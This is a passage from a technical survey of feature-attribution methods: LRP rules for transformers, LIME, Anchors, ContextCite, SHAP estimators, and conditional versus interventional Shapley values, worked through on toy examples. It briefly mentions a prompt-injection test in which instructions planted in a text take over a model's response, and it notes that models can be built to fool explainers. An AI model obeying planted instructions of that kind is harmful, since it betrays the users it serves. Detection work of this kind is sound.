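where zᵢ is the value that enters the softmax for token i, sᵢ the resulting attention weight and Rᵢ′ the relevance that this weight received from above. The expression in brackets is positive if the weight received more than a share sᵢ of the total relevance. In this way, a token can get credit for attracting attention as well as for what it contributed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses these rules to score tokens in models that take images and text, as part of a method for reducing false statements in their answers.

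With the equal split, two networks that compute the same function can again give different attributions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows this with the product x1 · x2 · x3. If a network first multiplies x1 by x2 and then multiplies by x3, the shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with x2 · x3, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though nothing about the function favours either order.

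The same paper reports that LRP scores agree more closely with leave-one-out scores when relevance bypasses the softmax and flows only through the values. This favours the simpler remedy, at least for predicting the effect of deleting a word. But leave-one-out gives redundant words no credit, so agreement with it does not show that the LRP scores are correct. A method that ignores how attention is directed also seems unlikely to give the more complete account of a transformer.

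Relevance can also be lost to the vectors that encode word order. Many transformers add a position vector to each token's vector. If the token vector contributes 3 to a unit and the position vector contributes 1, a quarter of the unit's relevance belongs to the position, and an analyst who reads only the token scores misses it. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) therefore treats each input as a token-position pair and adds rules that carry relevance to both.

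Some researchers use the same backward rules to score parts of the network instead of input features. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one replaced an activation inside a model, and it becomes unreliable in very large models because the gradients are noisy. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from LRP rules to find the groups of units that carry out a particular task.

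Each new architecture has needed new rules and new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that the software records when a network runs. If an operation needs an activation that the backward pass has not yet reached, the algorithm issues a "promise", continues down the graph until it finds stored values, and computes the missing activation from them. Skip connections can leave one branch waiting for another that can't proceed, so the algorithm lets promises travel ahead of the normal order. This could save researchers much of the work of adapting LRP to each model, but they would still have to choose how an operation such as multiplication divides its relevance.

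## Surrogates, or fitting a simple model around one input

Surrogate methods treat the model as a black box and take the feature scores from a simpler model, so they need no special rules for attention or normalisation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME).

### LIME step by step

LIME explains one prediction as follows:

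1. Describe the input x by on/off features that a person can read. In a text, each word is a feature. In an image, each feature is a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and "off" means grey.
2. Make N altered copies by switching off random sets of features.
3. Turn each on/off pattern z′ back into a text or image z, run the model on it and record f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
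5. Fit a linear model g(z′) = b + Σ wᵢz′ᵢ in which at most K of the coefficients wᵢ are nonzero.
6. Report the coefficients as the feature scores.

Step 5 is a weighted least-squares problem. LIME looks for the b and wᵢ that minimise

Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − g(z′) ]², summed over the N copies.

Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME first selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It then fits the coefficients of those K features by least squares.

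Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

Each setting affects the result. The on/off features limit what an explanation can express. For example, a model might classify sepia-toned photographs as retro, but no set of superpixels can represent a tone that covers the whole picture. The value used for "off" is the reference. K is the number of features in the explanation, and all other features score zero even if they had some effect. A larger N reduces random error but takes longer. With 5,000 copies, LIME explained a prediction of a random forest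 of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of the image network Inception took around ten minutes. The kernel width σ determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original.

### The fit and the coefficients

The capped sum at (1, 0.5) has only four on/off patterns, so we can query them all. With equal weights and no limit on K, least squares gives slopes of (0.75, 0.25) and an intercept of 0.125:

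| First feature | Second feature | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0.125 |
| on | off | 1 | 0.875 |
| off | on | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| on | on | 1 | 1.125 |

The surrogate's prediction is off by 0.125 on every pattern, and at the input itself it predicts 1.125, which the model can never output. Its coefficients are still correct as averages. Switching on the first feature raises the output by 1 if the second is off and by 0.5 if it is on, an average of 0.75. For the second feature, the changes are 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.25. A surrogate that fits badly can therefore still have meaningful coefficients, as long as the reader takes them as averages over the altered copies.

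A perfect fit can also come with misleading coefficients. A linear surrogate can match any three of the four patterns exactly. If the sample leaves out the pattern with only the second feature on, the slopes are (1, 0). If it leaves out the one with only the first feature on, they are (0.5, 0.5). Both surrogates fit their samples exactly, but the second feature has no effect in one and as much effect as the first feature in the other.

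Weighting the copies by closeness changes the slopes again. Suppose the original has weight 1, a copy with one feature off has weight 1/4, and the copy with both off has weight 1/16. The slopes become (0.6, 0.1), and the prediction at the input improves to 1.02. As the kernel narrows further, the surrogate fits better near the input, but its slopes approach the occlusion scores, (0.5, 0), so the second feature gets less and less credit. With either kernel, the slopes no longer sum to 1, so completeness fails. KernelSHAP, a related method, chooses the weights so that the slopes are Shapley values, which satisfy completeness.

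Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. This would show when a function bends too much for a linear surrogate, but it would not have revealed the problem in the two examples above, where the fit was perfect. They also tested LIME on models that people can read, such as small decision trees, limited to at most ten features per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features on average. This is good evidence that it finds the right features, but the test did not check the size or sign of their coefficients.

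### What LIME recovers from a linear model

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed how a version of LIME for tables explains a linear model, where the right answer is obvious. This version divides each column into four boxes at its quartiles. A feature counts as "on" when its value in the altered copy falls in the same box as in the original. They drew the copies from a normal distribution and weighted them by exp(−distance²/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width.

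Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough copies, the coefficient of feature j approaches aⱼcⱼ, where aⱼ is the feature's slope in the model and cⱼ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so it correctly gets a coefficient of zero. But the constant differs between features. For f = 10x1 − 10x2, with eight further features with no effect, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equal in size. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared.

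We can see why by rewriting cⱼ as the weighted average of the feature in copies inside the box minus its weighted average in copies outside it. Suppose a risk score rises by 2 points per year of age. Ages follow a normal distribution with quartiles at 40, 50 and 60, and the person is 42, so the box runs from 40 to 50. With a narrow kernel, the heavily weighted copies are close to 42, and those outside the box are mostly under 40. The average age is therefore higher inside the box, and the coefficient is positive. With a very wide kernel, the copies centre on 50 and those outside the box are older on average, so the coefficient is negative. At a width of about 11.5 years, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero.

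Garreau and von Luxburg point out the zero, and the change of sign follows from the same formula. The negative coefficient is an accurate comparison of people in their forties with everyone else in the weighted sample, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that the person's age lowers the risk score. The surrogate's prediction at the input is also generally wrong, even though the model is linear, because the surrogate only uses whether each feature is in its box.

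This analysis measures distance between the actual values, but the standard software compares the on/off patterns. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the standard version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For linear models, they again found coefficients proportional to the slopes. For models whose output is constant within regions of the input space, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that can make the explanation misleading.

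Results for other kinds of data are more encouraging. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the coefficients and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), if the model is smooth, a superpixel's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

### Different answers from repeated runs

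LIME draws new random copies of the input each time it runs, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this on breast cancer data by running LIME 100 times on one case and keeping five features each time. The random copies were one cause of the variation, and the lasso made LIME more likely to select irrelevant features.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls LIME stable if repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal explanations, and it measures this with two indices. According to the *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), one index checks whether the runs select the same features, and the other checks whether they give those features the same weights.

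The simplest remedy is to use more copies. In Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many copies. *S-LIME* increases the number until a statistical test indicates that the selection is stable. Another approach replaces the random copies with real training examples near the input. This removes the randomness, but according to *OptiLIME* (2020), the surrogate may then approximate the model badly where training examples are scarce.

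A narrow kernel can make LIME more sensitive to sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues expected the closeness weights to make it fairly robust. A copy with half of its 50 superpixels switched off is far from the original and gets almost no weight, so the fit depends on the few copies that happen to be close. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's coefficients converge if N is large enough, but the N required by the proof grows exponentially with both the number of features and 1/σ². It is far too pessimistic as a practical guide. For ten features, one of its factors is already about a trillion, although there are only 1,024 on/off patterns to query.

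More copies make the answer repeatable, but it still depends on the kernel. In the experiment with a width of 0.53, a larger sample would only bring the second coefficient closer to zero.

### The choice of neighbourhood

LIME assumes that a simple model can approximate the original near the input, and that the altered copies represent the neighbourhood the user cares about. Measuring the simple model's fit partly checks the first assumption. Whether the second holds depends on the user's question. An applicant refused a loan may want to know how the bank's model treats people like her. But the tabular version of LIME draws each feature independently, so her neighbourhood could include a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Such copies affect the simple model's coefficients, even though no such applicant exists.

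The kernel is part of this choice. For the capped sum, (0.75, 0.25) and (0.6, 0.1) are each correct for the weights that produced them, and the model does not determine which weights to use. Sarpong and Commey therefore list the distribution of altered inputs among the choices that a study should report. Someone can also build a model to mislead explainers that query off-distribution inputs, so a LIME explanation alone is weak evidence about a model whose developer has a reason to hide how it behaves.

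### Rules instead of scores

A surrogate need not be linear. Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues developed after LIME, explains a prediction with a rule such as "if the email contains this phrase, the filter marks it as spam". The rule is a list of conditions that the input meets. Its precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for an altered input that also meets them:

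precision(rule) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets the rule ).

A rule's coverage is the share of inputs that meet its conditions. Adding conditions usually raises precision but lowers coverage. The early version of the algorithm, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), searches for the shortest rule with high precision. *MAnchors* (2025) gives the later definition, in which the algorithm maximises coverage among the rules that reach a chosen precision with high probability. Both versions estimate precision by sampling, so the result still depends on how one alters the input.

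Suppose the spam filter marks an email as spam when the capped sum reaches 1, and each phrase is present in half the altered copies. At (1, 0.5), the rule "the first phrase is present" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The rule "the second phrase is present" has a precision of only 0.5, because that phrase is not enough on its own, so the anchor names only the first phrase. At (1, 1), either phrase is enough, so there are two equally good anchors, and someone who sees only one might think the other phrase doesn't matter.

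An anchor gives no scores, so it can't show which of its conditions mattered more. Unlike LIME's coefficients, it does state where the explanation applies, though that range can be very small. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows one rule with a precision of 0.96 but a coverage of 0.01, and another with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.37. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), which uses anchors to explain a classifier, notes that rules can become complicated or cover very few cases near the decision boundary. People often want explanations most for cases near that boundary.

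### Which passages an answer rests on

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a surrogate to find which parts of a supplied text led a language model to its answer. Each sentence of the text is an on/off feature. They delete a random set of sentences, feed the original answer back in and record the probability p that the model gives it. After repeating this with other random sets, they fit

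log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not. They use log-odds because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, while a linear model's predictions can take any value. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives all the altered copies equal weight, and on average each copy keeps half the sentences.

In one example, the text had 98 sentences, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model on only 32 altered versions. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements. ContextCite fits the coefficients with the lasso, which works here because an answer usually depends on a few sentences.

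The ContextCite paper tested the method with 32 to 256 deletions per answer on news summaries and two question-answering datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Even with 32 deletions, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. The tests measured how far the answer's probability fell after the top-ranked sentences were deleted, and how well the summed scores predicted the effects of random deletions. Both measures somewhat favour ContextCite, because it is fitted to predict the effects of deletions.

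The method has an advantage over leave-one-out when two passages each contain the whole answer. On the capped sum at (1, 1), leave-one-out assigns zero to both features. A linear fit to the four patterns assigns 0.5 to each, because one pattern removes both features.

A sentence with a high coefficient made the answer more likely, but it may not support the answer. If the model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should point to that sentence even though it doesn't support the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this difference to catch errors. They showed Llama-3-8B only the top-ranked sentences and asked it whether its own answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than showing it the whole text. They also planted instructions in the text to take over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent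 of the time.

These results do not show that ContextCite can tell whether an answer came from the text or from the model's memory, and in the tests in *Cited but Unused* it did no better than chance. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, examine documents that overlap with the training data, where the two sources are especially hard to tell apart. They compare the model's internal activations with and without a document and find some evidence of whether the model saw that document in training, but they do not claim to identify the source of any individual answer.

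ContextCite must fit a new surrogate for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this with AT2, which learns a single surrogate for many answers. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. AT2 learns a coefficient θₕ for each head h and scores a passage by

aᵢ = Σₕ θₕ · (attention that head h pays to passage i).

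Averaging the attention heads works well for some models and badly for others. AT2 learns which heads to rely on from the measured effects of deletions. Training it took 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring the passages for a new answer took less than half the time of a single run, and the scores were about as good as those of a surrogate fitted to that answer with many deletions. Running 32 deletions for every answer would take as many runs as the training after about 2,000 answers. However, AT2 needs the model's attention weights, so it is not a black-box method.

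Other recent work uses deletions without fitting a surrogate. Liaw and colleagues say that *SelfCite* (2025) trains language models to write better citations by using the effects of deletions as a reward. They also criticise surrogates because they have no formal guarantee of accuracy and fail when passages interact in nonlinear ways. Liaw and colleagues' own guarantee covers only leave-one-out scores, so their method would still give no credit to either of two passages that each contain the whole answer.

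## Shapley values, or averaging over every subset of features

Occlusion measures a feature's effect when all the other features are present, and adding only that feature to the reference measures its effect when all the others are absent. The Shapley value averages the effect over these two cases and all those in which only some of the others are present. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an attribution, the players are the features, and the winnings are the model's output minus its output at the reference.

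The method shares traits with three of the four families. It alters inputs and reruns the model, as perturbation methods do, and its scores divide up the output, as in a decomposition. KernelSHAP, its best-known estimator, obtains the scores by fitting a linear surrogate. In *GraphSVX*, Duval and Malliaros (2021) similarly describe their Shapley method for graph neural networks as bridging the gap between these categories.

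### Averaging over orders

Suppose we add the features to the reference one at a time, in random order, and write down how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the features in subset S are present, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over every subset S that leaves out i,

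where d is the number of features and |S| the number in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The capped sum at (1, 0.5) has two orders:

| Order | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| first, then second | 1 | 0 |
| second, then first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The scores sum to 1, so completeness holds. At (1, 1), where occlusion gives both features zero, each gets 0.5.

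The equally weighted linear surrogate for the capped sum also had slopes of 0.75 and 0.25. With two features, the other feature is either absent or present, and both methods weight these cases equally. With three features, the other two form four subsets, and the methods weight them differently. The surrogate gives each subset a weight of 1/4. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, so the empty subset and the full pair get 1/3 each and the two single-feature subsets get 1/6 each. If a model outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, a feature changes the output only when it joins the other two. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore 1/3, and the values sum to 1. The surrogate's slopes are 1/4 each and sum to 3/4.

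### Four axioms and one solution

Shapley showed that only this average satisfies four axioms: completeness (called efficiency here), linearity, dummy and symmetry. The case for integrated gradients uses the same axioms, but here they apply to the game v instead of the model f. A feature is a dummy if adding it to a subset never changes v, and symmetry applies to any two features that change v equally when added to any subset containing neither.

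The proof starts with very simple games. For each group T of features, let the game u_T pay 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to features outside T, symmetry gives the members equal scores, and efficiency makes each of those scores 1/|T|. Apart from a constant, any game is a weighted sum of these simple games, with exactly one possible set of weights α_T. Linearity then leaves only one possible score for feature i:

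φᵢ = Σ α_T / |T|, summed over every group T that contains i.

It remains to check that the average over orders satisfies the four axioms, which it does.

In the capped sum, the weights are 1 for the first feature, 0.5 for the second and −0.5 for the pair, because the two together add up to 1 instead of 1.5. The Shapley value subtracts half of this shortfall from each feature, which gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Integrated gradients divides the shortfall in proportion to the features' values, which gives 2/3 and 1/3.

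### SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko were already using Shapley values to explain predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected them to the rest of the field. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, all explain an output with a function of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ,

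where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then required three properties. Local accuracy means that φ₀ and the scores add up to f(x), and missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect on every subset grows or stays the same, its score must not fall. Building on a 1985 theorem by Young, they proved that only Shapley values have all three properties, and they named the resulting scores SHAP.

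*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates consistency with two decision trees that predict the risk of a disease. In model A, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20, and for a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 30. Model B adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, which leaves fever at 30 and raises cough to 35. Saabas's older method for trees considers only the order in which the tree splits on the features. Model A splits on fever first, so cough gets a score of 40. Model B splits on cough first, so cough's score drops to 25 even though cough matters more in this model.

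Lundberg and colleagues also showed model A to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split.

The axioms determine a unique set of scores only for a given v(S). Two analysts who use different rules for absent features define v(S) differently, so their scores can differ even though both sets satisfy the axioms.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

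The formula needs the output for all 2ᵈ subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a random sample of subsets by fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that the slopes are the Shapley values if the fit uses every subset and weights each one by

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full subsets, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the reference and at the input. Among the others, small and large subsets count most. With four features, a subset of one or three has weight 1/4 and a subset of two has weight 1/8.

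For the capped sum, the exact match requires the slopes to sum to 1. The fit then minimises (1 − φ₁)² + (0.5 − φ₂)², which gives (φ₁, φ₂) = (0.75, 0.25). The surrogate is off by 0.25 on each pattern with one feature, twice the error of the equally weighted surrogate, but it has no error on the prediction being explained.

For decision trees, no sampling is necessary. When a tree splits on a present feature, we follow the branch that the input takes. When it splits on an absent feature, we follow both branches and weight them by the share of training examples that went each way. Repeating this for every subset would take exponential time. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm instead processes all the subsets together, recording only the proportion of subsets of each size that reaches each branch. This is enough because a subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size.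 The running time grows with TLD² instead of TL2ᵈ, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, D the maximum depth and d the number of features. Explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

### Estimators since KernelSHAP

Later work reduces the number of model runs needed for a given accuracy. Paired sampling uses each drawn subset together with its complement, the set of all remaining features. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) combines paired sampling with a different way of drawing subsets. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large subsets more often than others, whereas the paper's method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then a random subset of that size. Musco and Witter prove that a number of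 runs growing roughly as d log d makes the regression nearly as good as one that uses all 2ᵈ subsets. The accuracy of the scores also depends on how well a linear function fits the game.

On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software. Paired sampling alone reduced its error by a factor of roughly four or more. All of these tests used tree models, whose exact Shapley values TreeSHAP can compute for comparison.

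*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) explains why pairing works so well. It proves that Shapley values depend only on the differences between v(S) and v(complement of S). In the capped sum, the output is 1 with only the first feature and 0.5 with only the second. If these outputs were 0.8 and 0.3, the difference would still be 0.5 and the scores would still be (0.75, 0.25). Pairing lets the regression separate this difference from the average of the two outputs, which doesn't affect the scores.

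Their own estimator, OddSHAP, models only the part of the game that determines the Shapley values. It uses boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) to find important groups of features, then fits a regression that includes those groups. With about 100 runs per feature, it had the lowest error of the estimators tested on the four tasks with 60 or more features. On the largest, with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP. On each of the four smaller tasks, another method had lower error.

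### Interactions in long inputs

One score per feature cannot show that two features work together, however accurate the estimate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although only the combination is positive. In the capped sum, the weight of −0.5 for the pair describes this kind of interaction, but the Shapley value divides it between the two features, so the scores no longer show it.

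Earlier methods for scoring groups of features go through every group up to a chosen size, which limits them to about 20 features. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy line, to choose which words to mask. It can then decode the important groups from the model's outputs without trying every group. On long inputs, SPEX predicted a language model's output for randomly masked texts up to 20 per cent better than methods with one score per feature.

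SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input of 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too, a pattern that boosted trees learn well. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, trains boosted trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the important groups from the trees. Its predictions were roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than those of a lasso fit with one coefficient per feature.

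Butler and colleagues also note that SHAP scores can predict the outputs for masked texts worse than a constant would. This can happen even when the estimates are correct. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if ten words are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 0.1, so with five words masked the remaining scores add up to 0.5, but the model outputs 0. Efficiency requires the scores to add up correctly for the full input, and in this example no scores that do so can also be accurate for every partial input.

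### What an absent feature means

The formula does not specify how to compute v(S) for a model that needs a value for every feature. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. Conditional Shapley values average the model's output over the values that the absent features could take given the present ones, as in conditional removal. Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal Shapley values, keep the present features fixed and draw the absent ones from the data regardless of the present features' values.

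Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a copied feature. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1. Both features are 0 or 1, with equal probability, and x2 is always a copy of x1. The input to explain is (1, 1):

| Present features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 |
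| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

The scores divide a difference of 0.5 between x1 and x2. The conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25), so x2 gets half the credit although the model never uses it. The interventional scores are (0.5, 0).

The conditional result is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game v rather than the model f. Knowing x2 raises the conditional v from 0.5 to 1, so x2 is not a dummy in that game. Anyone who cites the axioms in favour of Shapley values therefore has to check that the axioms still make sense for the model.

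Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Age and income may affect each other in the world, but the model's output depends only on the numbers entered. They therefore measure the effect of one number by setting it and leaving the others at their usual distribution, since changing one input does not change the rest. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the definition should have used interventional values instead of the conditional ones, so changing the software to match the original definition more closely makes it worse.

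Aas and colleagues drew the absent features from an estimated conditional distribution. Frye and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, for the same purpose. The main argument for conditional values is that interventional values run the model on impossible inputs, such as a flat with four bathrooms and 20 square metres. Such inputs can change the scores greatly. If the model in the copied-feature example is replaced with x1 + 100(x1 − x2), its output stays the same on every input that can occur, because x1 and x2 are always equal, and the conditional scores stay at (0.25, 0.25). The interventional scores become (50.5, −50), which describe how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive.

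Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring features to their average values. Predicted risk fell much more when they picked the features by interventional scores than by conditional ones. This was expected because, for a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the model's output changes when the feature is set to its average.

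In their other example, from biology, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, and may leave out the real cause. Conditional scores share the credit within the group, and ranking the genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores. Interventional scores gained some of the same advantage when the model spread its coefficients over correlated genes, so some of the benefit can come from choosing a more suitable model instead of a different kind of score.

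Conditional scores can also assign importance to features deliberately left out of a model. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, but its conditional scores still gave the index some importance because it correlates with features the model uses. If the omitted feature is a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, these scores could reveal indirect discrimination, though one can also check for such correlations directly.

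Interventional values are the better choice for explaining what a particular model does with its inputs, because a feature that the model never uses should not appear in an account of how it works. Chen and colleagues agree that most uses of explainable AI have this purpose. But interventional values share the off-distribution problem of perturbation methods, which is most serious when features are strongly correlated. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value so that users can see the model's behaviour and the dependence between features separately.

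### Whether the axioms suit explanations

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues argue that neither rule for absent features is satisfactory. Conditional values require another model of how the features are related, and interventional values require evaluating the original model on out-of-distribution inputs. Chen and colleagues reply that having two rules for two purposes is not a flaw in the Shapley value.

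Kumar and colleagues also trace some of the problems to the axioms themselves. The capped sum at (1, 1) shows why axioms that work well for dividing money may not suit explanation. Its Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), the same as the AND model's, yet removing one feature changes nothing in the capped sum and brings the AND model's output to zero. A bank customer who wants to know what to change needs this distinction, which the scores don't show. The group weights do, since the pair's weight is −1 in the capped sum and +1 in the AND model. This is a good reason to report interactions alongside the scores, at least when there are few enough to read.

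Symmetry can also fail at the level of the model. Suppose f = x1 + x2, the input is (2, 2), and the averages in the data are 1.9 for x1 and 1.1 for x2. The scores are (0.1, 0.9), although the model treats the features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues consider this correct, because x2 is further from its average and so contributes more to the difference from the average output.

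Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can give credit to features irrelevant to a decision and none to features that determine it. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs 0 when x2 = 1 and 4 when x2 = 0. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so x2 is irrelevant. If the features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is 1.5 and the Shapley values are (0, −0.5), so the irrelevant feature gets all the credit. The conditional and interventional rules agree here, so choosing between them does not help. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading importance under certain model structures as a known limitation of these scores.

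One reply is that the scores explain why the output is 0.5 below average, not why it is exactly 1. Learning that x1 = 1 lowers the expected output by 0.5 if x2 is unknown and raises it by 0.5 if x2 is known to be 1. These effects cancel, so x1 gets a score of zero. The calculation is sound, but few people would guess from that score that x1 decided the outcome.

The other reply keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The scores for the same model become (1, 0), as Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of relevance requires. However, a feature that raises the probability of a decision from 10 to 99 per cent adds nothing to v, because the decision is still not certain. Checking whether features guarantee the output also requires reasoning about every possible input, which is much harder than running the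 model on a sample.

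## What the families share, and what none can guarantee

For the capped sum at (1, 0.5) with reference (0, 0), the methods described so far give these scores:

| Method | First feature | Second feature | Sum | Choice behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one feature to the reference | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | measures each feature with the other absent |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | measures each feature with the other present |
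| RISE | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | averages the output itself instead of a change in it |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | uses the slope at the input |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | averages slopes around the input |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | multiplies the slope at the input by the feature's value |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | averages slopes all the way from the reference |
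| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | splits the activations at the input, with no reference |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | splits the change in activations since the reference |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | fits all four on/off patterns equally |
| LIME, weights favouring the input | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | fits the patterns near the input more closely |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | averages over both orders of adding the features |

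Every row is calculated correctly, but the families are a poor guide to which rows match. Integrated gradients matches DeepLIFT, and gradient times input matches basic LRP, although the methods in each pair come from different families. Occlusion and RISE belong to the same family, but only one of them gives the second feature a nonzero score.

### Where the differences vanish

Most of the disagreement disappears if the model is linear, f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, and the reference is zero. Removing feature i then lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ whatever the other features are, so occlusion and Shapley values both give wᵢxᵢ. The slope is wᵢ everywhere, so gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same product. Basic LRP distributes the output in proportion to these products and gives the same values. For the flat with one bathroom and 100 square metres, all five methods return 50,000 and 200,000.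 The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the coefficients, 50,000 and 2,000, because they measure how much the output changes per unit of each feature.

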